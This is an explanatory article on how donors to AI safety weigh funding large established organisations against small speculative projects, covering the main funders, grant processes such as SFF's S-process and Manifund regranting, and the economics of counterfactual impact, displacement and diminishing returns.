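# Large, well-funded AI safety organisations or small speculative projects: how donors judge the difference their money makes

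## How AI safety projects get their money

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who co-founded the research training programme MATS, had a budget from other donors to spend on AI safety. He gave the fellowship organisation PIBBSS only $25,000, the smallest sum it would accept, because he thought his money mattered more at smaller and more speculative projects, as he explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Other donors to the field face the same problem. A large organisation with a good record is the safer bet, but it will probably find money elsewhere, while a small untested project may not.

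AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways that nobody intended or can easily stop. It includes technical research, policy work, and training people to do both. AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Outside those companies, the field consists mostly of charities, university groups and independent researchers, who rely largely on grants. Many of their donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given sum does the most good. This helps explain why so much of the reasoning behind these grants is public.

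### Who pays

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the couple still supply most of its money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and groups into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

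Manifund, a website where projects post public requests for money, keeps a running list of the other funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The sums below come from the bulletin as it stood on 1 November 2026. The percentages are each funder's share of the column's total, about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
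| Coefficient Giving | Large philanthropic funder | $409M (72%) | $1,000M (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60M (11%) | $200M (11%) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M (5%) | $100M (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with a focus on Europe and Asia | no figure | $100M (5%) |
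| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Committee process, mainly for Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M (6%) | $64M (3%) |
| Lightcone Commons | New committee process for several funders | $0 | $45M (2%) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M (3%) | $40M (2%) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M (2%) | $20M (1%) |
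| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | almost nothing | $11M (under 1%) |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund for people and young organisations | no figure | about $10M (under 1%) |
| Manifund | Open platform and regranting programme | $6M (1%) | $8M (under 1%) |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), now the Transformative AI Fund | Public fund for small early grants | $1.2M (under 1%) | $4M (under 1%) |

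Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds $85 million from a second Coefficient fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. The 2026 column is less reliable than the 2025 one because much of it consists of plans. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological and cyber threats. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total rises to 62%.

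There are also fewer separate sources of money than rows in the table. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. Coefficient does get some money from other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts the funding it directed for donors other than Good Ventures at over $200 million, across all the causes it supports. Even so, when a donor considers who else might fund a project, the candidates are often the same two or three people.

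Governments also fund AI safety, but Manifund's table has no row for them and their contribution is hard to isolate. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but that sum includes money from AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

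Individual donors are harder still to count, because they give both directly and through the funds above. About 2,000 people gave through Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, according to the title of its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview is now closing that fund, and the LTFF, the other well-known public fund, closed in August 2026. Both closures affect Giving What We Can's advice to donors, as its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains. The organisation had relied on its evaluation of the LTFF, which it does not think applies to a successor with a new team.

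### How each kind of funder decides

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its staff's research, though it also runs open calls for some kinds of work. A grantmaker investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The process can be fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Its grants have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million, and the 232 it made in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million.

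Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. This favours large grants, because a $50,000 project can take nearly as long to investigate as a $5 million one. Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders of new safety organisations, starts at $200,000 even for the earliest stage. Longview also rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to Manifund (2025). Coefficient does reach smaller recipients, but increasingly through other organisations. In September 2026 it handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to support the programme. BlueDot also makes "rapid grants", for which applicants wait five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these, worth about $3,000 each.

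A committee fund spreads the decision over several evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records that twelve evaluators advised Tallinn on the fund's grants in 2025, working in a main track and two smaller ones for projects on fairness and freedom. The S-process is an algorithm for combining evaluators' opinions. Lightcone Commons also uses a version of it, which the LTFF's outgoing head described in *Closing the LTFF*. In that version, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

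The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended 88 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000 each. The process is slow. Applications for the main 2026 round closed in April, and the results came out on 30 September. For urgent needs, SFF gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants outside the round. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, the funding its evaluators recommended beyond what Tallinn gave.

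The LTFF was a smaller committee, whose managers did most of their work elsewhere in the field and spent a minority of their time on grants. A former member, commenting on Manifund's 2023 launch of its regranting programme, said that managers scored each proposal and the fund paid for those whose average score was above a threshold. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Small grants can be awkward to make. In giving his reasons for closing the fund, the outgoing head said that many of the grants he was keenest on went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics, and that these created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects most grants to stay below $150,000.

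A regrantor can choose a grant without anyone's prior agreement. The FTX Future Fund pioneered this model, and Manifund adopted it in 2023 with 14 regrantors, each with between $50,000 and $400,000. Donors give money to Manifund's charity and divide it among regrantors they choose. The regrantor picks a project, often after talking to the people behind it, and writes a public explanation of the grant. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission before sending the money, which can arrive within a week of the recommendation.

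By 2025 a regrantor's usual budget was $100,000 or more. Manifund described the typical grant as $5,000 to $50,000, but its record of regrantors' largest recent grants runs from about $12,000 to $200,000. The programme is far smaller than Coefficient. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and sets a target of $5 million for a larger programme.

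The argument for letting people with other jobs hand out money as "regrantors" is that they have private knowledge of the projects. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* gives the example of Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who in 2023 was the main funder of the group that became Timaeus. He had already mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland, so he knew things about the team that a stranger could not have learned from an application form. Such closeness can also lead regrantors to favour friends, and Manifund's rules even allow them to fund their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. Manifund can veto any grant but says it will strongly defer to the regrantor's judgement, so the public write-up is the main check.

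How private donors decide depends a good deal on how much they have to give. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and admits donors of more than $100,000 to its private funds. Coefficient seeks partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Manifund pitches regranting to people who give $50,000 or more. People with less can give to a public fund or fund a project directly, though those who choose their own project usually have no staff and little time to investigate.

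EA Funds argues that most individuals do better by giving through a fund, because donors without good contacts hear mainly about organisations with communications teams, which tend to need extra money least. EA Funds was raising money at the time, and it acknowledges that a well-connected donor may do better than its recommendations. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* takes a similar view of pooled funds in general, though Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund.

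Private gifts have no usual size, but Manifund's figures give a rough idea of what they add up to for each project. The 144 projects funded there in 2025 received an average of about $41,000 from all their donors combined. Individuals and regrantors did not supply all of that money. AISTOF alone gave $2.77 million of the $7.05 million donated through the site in the first ten months of 2026.

### Large organisations and small projects

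A large AI safety organisation has salaried staff, a public record of results and dedicated fundraisers. One example is Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on using AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Organisations of this size often have several big backers at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the funders that made commitments to FAR.AI, a research group, in 2025.

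A small speculative project may be one person with an idea and enough money to live on for a few months. In 2023, for instance, two regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000, which paid for six months of his work. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a new platform for such projects, planned grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and said that big funders could not serve that range. The platform's first round, in 2026, divided $1 million among 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of $30,303. One year of Coefficient's support for Redwood would cover more than a thousand grants of that size.

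Many groups fall between these two. Manifund tells its regrantors that an organisation that has raised $1 million or more no longer counts as small, and that the big funders should already know about it. But a small budget does not always mean an untested idea. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers try out research projects, has run ten editions and was seeking only $126,000 for the basic costs of a later one.

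Each project that raises money on Manifund chooses a minimum funding amount and a funding goal. Donors' pledges must reach the minimum by a deadline before Manifund pays out any of them, and if they fall short, the donors get their money back. The goal is the full amount the project hopes to raise. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000 for the camp. Kidd's $25,000 pledge to PIBBSS was exactly its minimum, so it was enough on its own to release the money.

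## Counterfactual impact and displaced funding

A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Kidd's pledge released the money to PIBBSS, but its impact depends on whether another donor would have met the minimum. If no one else would have, the pledge achieved whatever PIBBSS did with the money, but it achieved much less if someone else would have pledged the same sum a week later.

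What would have happened without a donation is ambiguous, because the donor might have kept the money or given it to something else. *What should counterfactual donation mean* (2017) describes someone who promises $50 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, if another person does some task. If the $50 would have gone to similar work anyway, doing the task changes very little. A donor choosing between projects can avoid this ambiguity by comparing each possible gift with not giving at all and picking whichever does the most good.

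An organisation's average results can also mislead a donor. GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which AMF spends its first $1 million in the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives. It spends a further $2 million in areas with less malaria and saves 250. The average cost per life saved is about $6,700, but for a donor who gives after the first $1 million it is $8,000. The $8,000 figure reflects marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, which is what matters to a new donor.

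### What a gift does to a project's budget

Some gifts provide money that no other funder would have given, so they increase the project's budget by the full amount and let it do things it otherwise could not.

Other gifts bring funding forward. If a regrantor paid in April 2026 for a project that SFF would otherwise have backed that September, the project got its money about five months earlier. This matters a lot if the researcher would otherwise have taken another job, but very little if the work could wait. The gift also has a further effect, because SFF can spend the money it saved on something else.

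A gift can also replace money that another funder would have given at about the same time. In another of GiveWell's examples, GiveWell has $15 million to hand out. Its best option is a vitamin A programme that needs $5 million, and its next best is AMF's nets, which need $20 million. A donor then gives $50 to the vitamin programme. GiveWell can now give that programme $50 less, so it gives AMF $50 more, and the donor has in effect paid for nets. GiveWell calls this displacement "funging", from "fungibility".

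How much other funding a gift displaces depends on how the other funder behaves. In *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), GiveWell considered a policy under which Good Ventures would wait for other donors to give and then fill the remaining funding gaps at GiveWell's top charities. Every dollar from an individual would then have displaced a dollar from Good Ventures. GiveWell decided against this because it would have given individuals a reason to stop donating. Displacement can also take a year or more. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, GiveWell accepted that a gift to a charity might lead Good Ventures to give that charity less the following year, though it thought the link was weak.

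### Putting a value on displacement

A donor can combine these effects in a short formula. Let d be the share of a gift that displaces other money. Let A be the value of the next dollar to the project, and B the value of what the displaced funder does with each dollar it gets back. For every dollar the donor gives, the project ends up with only 1 − d dollars more, and the displaced funder has d dollars to spend elsewhere. So:

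Value per dollar = (1 − d) × A + d × B

A and B are the donor's own estimates, in the same units. The share d can stand for a probability, because an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for everything is equivalent, on average, to a certainty that it would have paid for 80%.

Suppose a large organisation can do 1.0 units of good with its next dollar, but 80% of any gift to it displaces other money. A small speculative project can do only 0.7 units with its next dollar, but only 10% of any gift displaces other money. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

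| | A | d | Value if B = 0.9 | Value if B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Small speculative project | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

If B is 0.9, the gift to the large organisation is worth 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Most of that value comes from what the displaced funder does next, which the donor may never find out. The small project is the better gift only when B is below about 0.61.

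A high rate of displacement is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid large organisations. A donor who turns one down only because someone else will fund it is treating B as zero, which assumes that the other funder's money would achieve nothing elsewhere. This makes the choice look much easier than it is, because the large organisation then scores 0.2 and the small project 0.63.

A donor can also use the formula to judge when a more accurate estimate of d is worthwhile. Raising d by 0.1 changes the value of a gift by 0.1 × (B − A). For the large organisation, that is a loss of 0.01 when B is 0.9, so it hardly matters whether d is 0.8 or 0.4. When B is 0.3, the loss is 0.07 and the same difference in d could change the decision, because the large organisation would come out ahead if d were below about 0.49.

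B depends on how a donor judges another funder's grants, so donors will disagree about it. A donor who shares a large funder's priorities should set B high. One who thinks the funder backs the wrong kinds of research should set it low, or below zero if the next grant looks harmful. The relevant grant is the one the funder would make with a little more money, which will usually be weaker than its average grant because it has already funded the projects it likes best.

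Some funders try to make their last dollar equally useful everywhere. Coefficient Giving, for example, said it expected its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations to bring the value of GiveWell's last dollar roughly level with Coefficient's own "funding bar", the standard a grant has to meet. If Coefficient did the same in AI safety, the next dollar at each organisation it supports would be worth about as much as the next dollar it granted elsewhere. For a donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement, A and B would then be nearly equal at those organisations, and displacement would barely reduce the donor's impact. A donor who rates one of those organisations far above the bar would expect displacement to reduce their impact much more.

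The formula assumes that the displaced funder spends the money reasonably soon. Because Coefficient is short of staff time, money it gets back may sit unspent until a grantmaker can find a use for it. This delay lowers B for anyone who thinks early work on AI safety is worth more than later work. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the money goes to a project a third funder would have supported, in which case B is partly the value of whatever that third funder does instead.

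### When a gift draws in other money

Leverage, the opposite of displacement, occurs when a gift causes other funders to give more. Charities like to advertise it and can easily overstate it. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

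GiveWell has counted such cases in three ways over the years:

- Until 2014 or so it added up everybody's costs, which gives $10 per life.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's spending by half, because the alternative was half as good. That gives $7.50.
- Since late 2017 it has counted only the charity's $5,000, and subtracted the 250 lives from the 1,000. That gives about $6.67.

A charity that ignored the 250 lives would claim a cost of $5 per life. The formula gives GiveWell's current answer if d is negative. Here d is −1, because each dollar from the charity brings in another dollar. A is 0.1 lives per dollar and B is 0.05, so the value is 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives per dollar, or $6.67 per life. The same applies to a small AI safety grant that persuades a large funder to join in. The large funder's money counts in the grant's favour only to the extent that it does more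 good than it otherwise would have.

### How much other money do gifts displace?

Most of the economic evidence concerns whether government grants to a charity reduce private donations to it, an effect called crowding out. In the simplest theory, taxpayers care only about the charity's total income, so they cut their own gifts by as much as the government adds and crowding out is complete. People who also enjoy giving would cut their gifts by less.

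A simple comparison of government grants and private donations reveals little about whether one displaces the other, because events such as hurricanes raise both at once. To isolate changes in grants that had nothing to do with a charity's popularity, Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used shifts in the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affect how much public money charities in that state receive. They studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. Grants and donations appeared almost unrelated before this adjustment, but after it, each extra $1,000 in grants reduced private donations by $757.

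The donors themselves barely reacted, but the charities spent $141 less on fundraising for each $1,000 they received. A dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so this cut accounts for roughly $800 in lost donations, slightly more than the total fall in donations. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that many charities set a target for the year and stop asking once they reach it, even when further asking would easily pay for itself.

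The 75% figure is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 134%. The estimate also depends on which charities are included, falling to 55% without those that work on crime and law and rising to 126% with environmental ones. However, Canadian data also suggest that crowding out is large. Andreoni and Payne (2013) followed more than 13,000 charities for up to 15 years in *Crowding Oot*. According to Andreoni, crowding out there was close to 100%, and reduced fundraising explained 64% of it. Individuals who gave directly gave more when a charity won a grant, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.

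Results from Britain are quite different. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme for projects needing £60,000 or more. About 61% of the applications succeeded. They compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed after the decision, then repeated the comparison using only applications whose scores could have led to either result.

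For charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each £1 of grant raised total income by almost exactly £1 over five years, so on average the grant displaced no other income. For those between £100,000 and £1 million, each £1 raised income by £1.64, which suggests that grants attracted other money, but the estimate was imprecise and did not hold up well among the borderline cases. The researchers found no clear effect above £1 million. This is weak evidence about displacement at large charities, because a typical grant was less than 1% of the income of the very largest, so its effect would have been hard to detect. Charities that won grants also seemed somewhat less likely to close.

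Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the difference from the American results may come from what the grants paid for. The lottery usually funded a distinct new activity, for which a charity might not have sought money elsewhere. The grants were also large for the smaller recipients. Among charities with incomes below £100,000, the median grant was more than twice the median annual income.

### What this evidence says about AI safety

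The British study is the closest match to a small speculative project, because a regrantor who pays for six months of someone's research is likewise funding a separate piece of work with a sum that is large for the recipient. This gives some support to a low value of d, such as the 0.1 in the example above. But the study covers charities that provide local services, and a lone researcher in a field where the same few funders see most proposals may have better alternative sources of funding than those charities.

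The American and Canadian figures are a poor guide to large AI safety organisations. They describe charities with many private donors, most of whom probably never heard about the grant. An organisation such as FAR.AI has a handful of big backers, who employ people to find out what the others are doing. Andreoni and colleagues say that foundations are probably better informed than individual donors, and that foundations in Canada appeared to give less when the government gave more. Displacement in AI safety could therefore result mainly from the funders' own decisions, which accounted for little of the displacement in the American data.

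Reduced fundraising may still matter. A small team that reaches its funding goal on Manifund has a reason to stop writing applications and go back to research. A donor can ask whether the organisation would keep fundraising after receiving the gift. In the American study, charities that had kept up their fundraising would have lost no donations.

These studies show how much money a charity loses but not where the money goes, so none of them measures B. Andreoni and Payne note that some of it must reach other charities, but say they know of no estimate of how much.

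GiveWell tries to estimate both parts. For each charity, its staff judge how likely other funders are to pay for the same work, and how much good those funders would otherwise do with the money. In 2017 they estimated a 70% chance that nobody else would pay for an extra programme of malaria medicine for children, and a 40% chance that nobody else would pay for an extra distribution of nets. In the formula's terms, d was about 0.3 for the medicine and 0.6 for the nets.

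Overall, GiveWell lowered its estimate of AMF's cost-effectiveness by about 20%. This is far less than 60%, partly because the method also counts what the other funders do with the money they keep. The same adjustment doubled the estimate for one deworming charity. Governments and drug companies were paying about 60% of the cost of the programmes it supported, and GiveWell thought most of those resources would otherwise have gone to less valuable work.

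An AI safety funder could easily copy one of GiveWell's checks. GiveWell looked at net distributions that AMF had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. An AI safety funder could follow up the projects it turned down and count how many got funding elsewhere within a year. The count would be a rough guide at best, since rejected projects tend to be weaker than accepted ones, but it would be better than a guess.

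GiveWell's numbers do not carry over to AI safety, because GiveWell can express A and B in lives saved, while AI safety donors have no common unit and must rely on judgement for both. GiveWell is also not very sure of its figures. It settles on a best guess for displacement, such as 20%, because it has to make a decision, and publishes a range around it (GiveWell, 2024). In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a follow-up to a search for flaws in its own work, GiveWell gives itself 5 out of 10 for studying how its grants affect other funders. It had paid $197,000 for an outside review, but had put off most other work on the subject while it dealt with cuts to American aid.

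The uncertainty remains even for very large grants. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), GiveWell says it is "moderately uncertain" about the longer-term effects of a $96 million grant on other funders. According to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, GiveWell thought that half the nets in another large purchase, of 92 million, would otherwise have gone unfunded. That piece also argues that donors to GiveWell's charities do good in a second way, by freeing GiveWell's money for other strong grants, which is the term d × B in the formula.

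### When several donors claim the same impact

Adding up different donors' counterfactual impact can count the same money more than once. Suppose that four people each pledge $5,000 towards the $20,000 minimum that AI Safety Camp set on Manifund, and that nobody else would have replaced a missing pledge. If any one of them had not pledged, the camp would have received nothing. Each can therefore truthfully claim to have caused the whole $20,000 payout, and their claims add up to $80,000.

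Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that judging donations by their counterfactual impact can lead donors to make worse choices. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim all 15 units. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10, but the total is 20. Donors who want to claim as much as possible will therefore prefer P, even though Q and R together produce more good.

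Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from game theory. A donor's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join a project, averaged over every order in which the donors could join. If Alice joins P first, she adds nothing, because the project achieves nothing with half the money. If she joins second, she adds 15. Her Shapley value is therefore 7.5, and so is Bob's. The shares always add up to the total, and equal contributors get equal shares. Alice and Bob could each get 10 from Q or R, so donors who tried to maximise their Shapley values would fund Q and R, which together achieve more than P.

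Shapley values also account for displacement, where counterfactual impacts can add up to less than the total achieved. In a second example from Sempere, AMF buys $1 million worth of nets. Without AMF, the British aid department would have bought $500,000 worth, and it has no other use for the money. AMF's counterfactual impact is therefore $500,000 worth of nets and the department's is zero, even though $1 million worth of nets exists. The Shapley values are $750,000 for AMF and $250,000 for the department, which add up to the full $1 million.

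This works well for sharing out credit, but a donor who uses it to decide what to fund can choose badly. Suppose that Bob has already sent his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back. Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. If she compares her share of the credit, 7.5 against 10, she will choose Q and produce 5 fewer units. Or suppose that a project worth 30 units needs one donor and already has one who will certainly pay, while a project worth 10 has none. A second donor to the first project would get half the credit, 15 units, without adding anything.

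Defenders of Shapley values reply that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed and redo the calculation. She would then choose P. But this amounts to asking what her gift would change, which is the counterfactual question.

Counterfactual reasoning does not always push Alice and Bob towards P, either. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing at P and 10 units at Q, so she should choose Q. Both the good outcome (funding Q and R) and the bad one (funding P) are stable once each donor expects the other to stick to it. Alice and Bob need to talk before either pays. They would then see that 20 units is more than 15, and would not need a rule for sharing the credit.

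Sempere's argument is strongest for funders who deal with one another year after year. Alice may be unable to change where Bob gives his $1,000 this year, but what she does now could affect where he gives next year. A careful estimate of her counterfactual impact would include that effect, although it is very hard to predict. A donor who looks only at this year's grants will leave it out.

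## The value of the next dollar to an organisation

An organisation usually does its most valuable work first. A research group with money for one post hires the strongest candidate and starts on its best idea. With money for ten posts, it also hires weaker candidates and tries less promising ideas, and its senior staff have less time for each person. The next dollar therefore tends to do less good than the one before it, which economists call diminishing returns.

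Room for more funding is the amount an organisation could use well beyond what it already expects to receive. If a laboratory could use $5 million well next year and expects to get $4 million, its room for more funding is $1 million. If another funder then promises that $1 million, the laboratory is no longer an excellent use of the next dollar, even though its work is as good as before.

Whether another donation is a good use of money depends on the donor's other options. The laboratory could probably do something useful with a sixth million. A donor would stop at five million if they knew of a better project elsewhere, but might otherwise keep giving.

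Returns sometimes increase before they diminish. A researcher who needs $40,000 to leave a job for six months may be unable to do anything with $10,000, so the fourth $10,000 is worth far more than the first. Very small projects are the most likely to have this problem, and setting a minimum funding amount on Manifund is one way to avoid it.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much room an organisation has for more funding. Habryka (2026) makes this point in *Lightcone Commons*, which launches the platform, and adds that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. SFF tries to address this by having its evaluators estimate the value of each additional dollar to each applicant.

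### How the S-process works

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation", because the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, can see on screen how the grants would change if they or the funder changed their minds. It works roughly as follows:

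1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they assess. The curve gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding, and it can fall or stay flat but never rise. In earlier rounds, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between.
2. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, which gives the value of letting that person direct the first dollar, the next dollar, and so on.
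3. The program takes a small sum, $1,000 in earlier rounds, and assigns it to the recommender whose curve is highest at that point. It then gives the money to whichever applicant that recommender values most.
4. The program moves along both curves and repeats the step until it has spent the budget.

Every recommender's curve is based on the total an applicant has received from all recommenders so far. If one recommender has already given an applicant $100,000, the others judge what that applicant would do with the next dollar. The recommenders also meet to debate their estimates and can revise them until late in the round.

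Suppose a funder has $500,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben. The applicants are a laboratory, a training programme and a lone researcher. To keep the example short, the allocation program hands out $100,000 at a time. Ann and Ben value each successive $100,000 as follows.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: laboratory | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Ann: training programme | 8 | 7 | 5 |
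| Ann: lone researcher | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: training programme | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: lone researcher | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The funder puts the value of letting Ann direct successive sums of $100,000 at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and of letting Ben do so at 9, 5 and 3. The program then spends the budget in this order:

| Payment | Who directs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann (10, against 9 for Ben) | Laboratory, which Ann values at 10 |
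| 2 | Ben (9, against 8 for Ann) | Lone researcher, whom Ben values at 9 |
| 3 | Ann (8, against 5) | Training programme, at 8 |
| 4 | Ann (6, against 5) | Training programme again, at 7 |
| 5 | Ben (5, against 4) | Laboratory again, at 4 |

The laboratory and the training programme each receive $200,000, and the researcher receives $100,000. Ann ranked the researcher last, but Ben's enthusiasm was enough for the researcher to be funded. The S-process helps speculative projects in this way because they often have one keen supporter and several doubters.

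If the funder found another $100,000, Ann would direct it to the training programme, because she values a third payment to the programme at 5 and a third payment to the laboratory at 3. The training programme is therefore the better place for the next dollar, even though both recommenders consider the laboratory the better organisation and rated its first $100,000 higher.

Lightcone Commons has evaluators make much the same judgement in a simpler form. An evaluator might write that project Alpha should get money until the next dollar there does only as much good as a dollar to project Beta, and that both should then get money until the next dollar to either does only as much good as a dollar to project Gamma. If one funder wants a project to receive $100,000 and another wants it to receive $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

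These estimates are often rough. For its 2026 round, SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work and required them to form opinions on at least 50 of roughly 200 proposals, which allows at most about 36 minutes per proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, has spent more than 30 hours on every round, and sometimes several times as much. He writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he still felt short of time in 2026. He also says that a single figure for the value of the next dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations.

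Some recommenders also struggle to turn their views into curves. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by another recommender from that year, describes a colleague whose curves initially fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. After the writer objected, the colleague changed the curves to show that some applicants could use more. A recommender who thought the story might be about them replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

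### Where the next $5 million and $15 million would have gone

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round. It then ran the program again with larger budgets to show other donors where more money could go. To simulate an extra $5 million, SFF used Tallinn's existing curves for the recommenders, which already covered that amount. For an extra $15 million, it distributed the first $5 million the same way and divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportions derived from those curves.

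SFF published a result only if it came to at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the applicant asked for. The list's 55 entries total $4.85 million in the smaller scenario and $14.22 million in the larger one. Each applicant's larger figure includes the smaller one.

The table below compares some well-known organisations with three small applicants. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the Center for AI Safety does research and field-building. The last column gives the extra money in the $15 million scenario as a percentage of the 2025 recommendation.

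| Applicant | Recommended in 2025 | Extra if budget rose by $5M | Extra if budget rose by $15M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 | 221% |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 | 66% |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 | 163% |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 | 100% |
| MATS | $289,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 | 76% |
| Mindstream Project | $100,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 | 110% |
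| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 47% |
| Modeling Cooperation | $66,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 15% |

Small applicants did not get most of the extra money in the $15 million scenario, which suggests that large organisations had not already used up their good options. METR gained more than any other applicant listed here, both in dollars and relative to its original recommendation. Two of the three small applicants gained the least, but the recommendation for the third, Mindstream, more than doubled.

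Two of these additional sums may not correspond to any money the organisation still lacked, because SFF makes some payments before a round ends. The Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 in this way, more than its recommendation and the extra $90,000 combined. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000, while its recommendation and the extra $40,000 total only $125,000.

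### Why a larger sum does not mean a better next dollar

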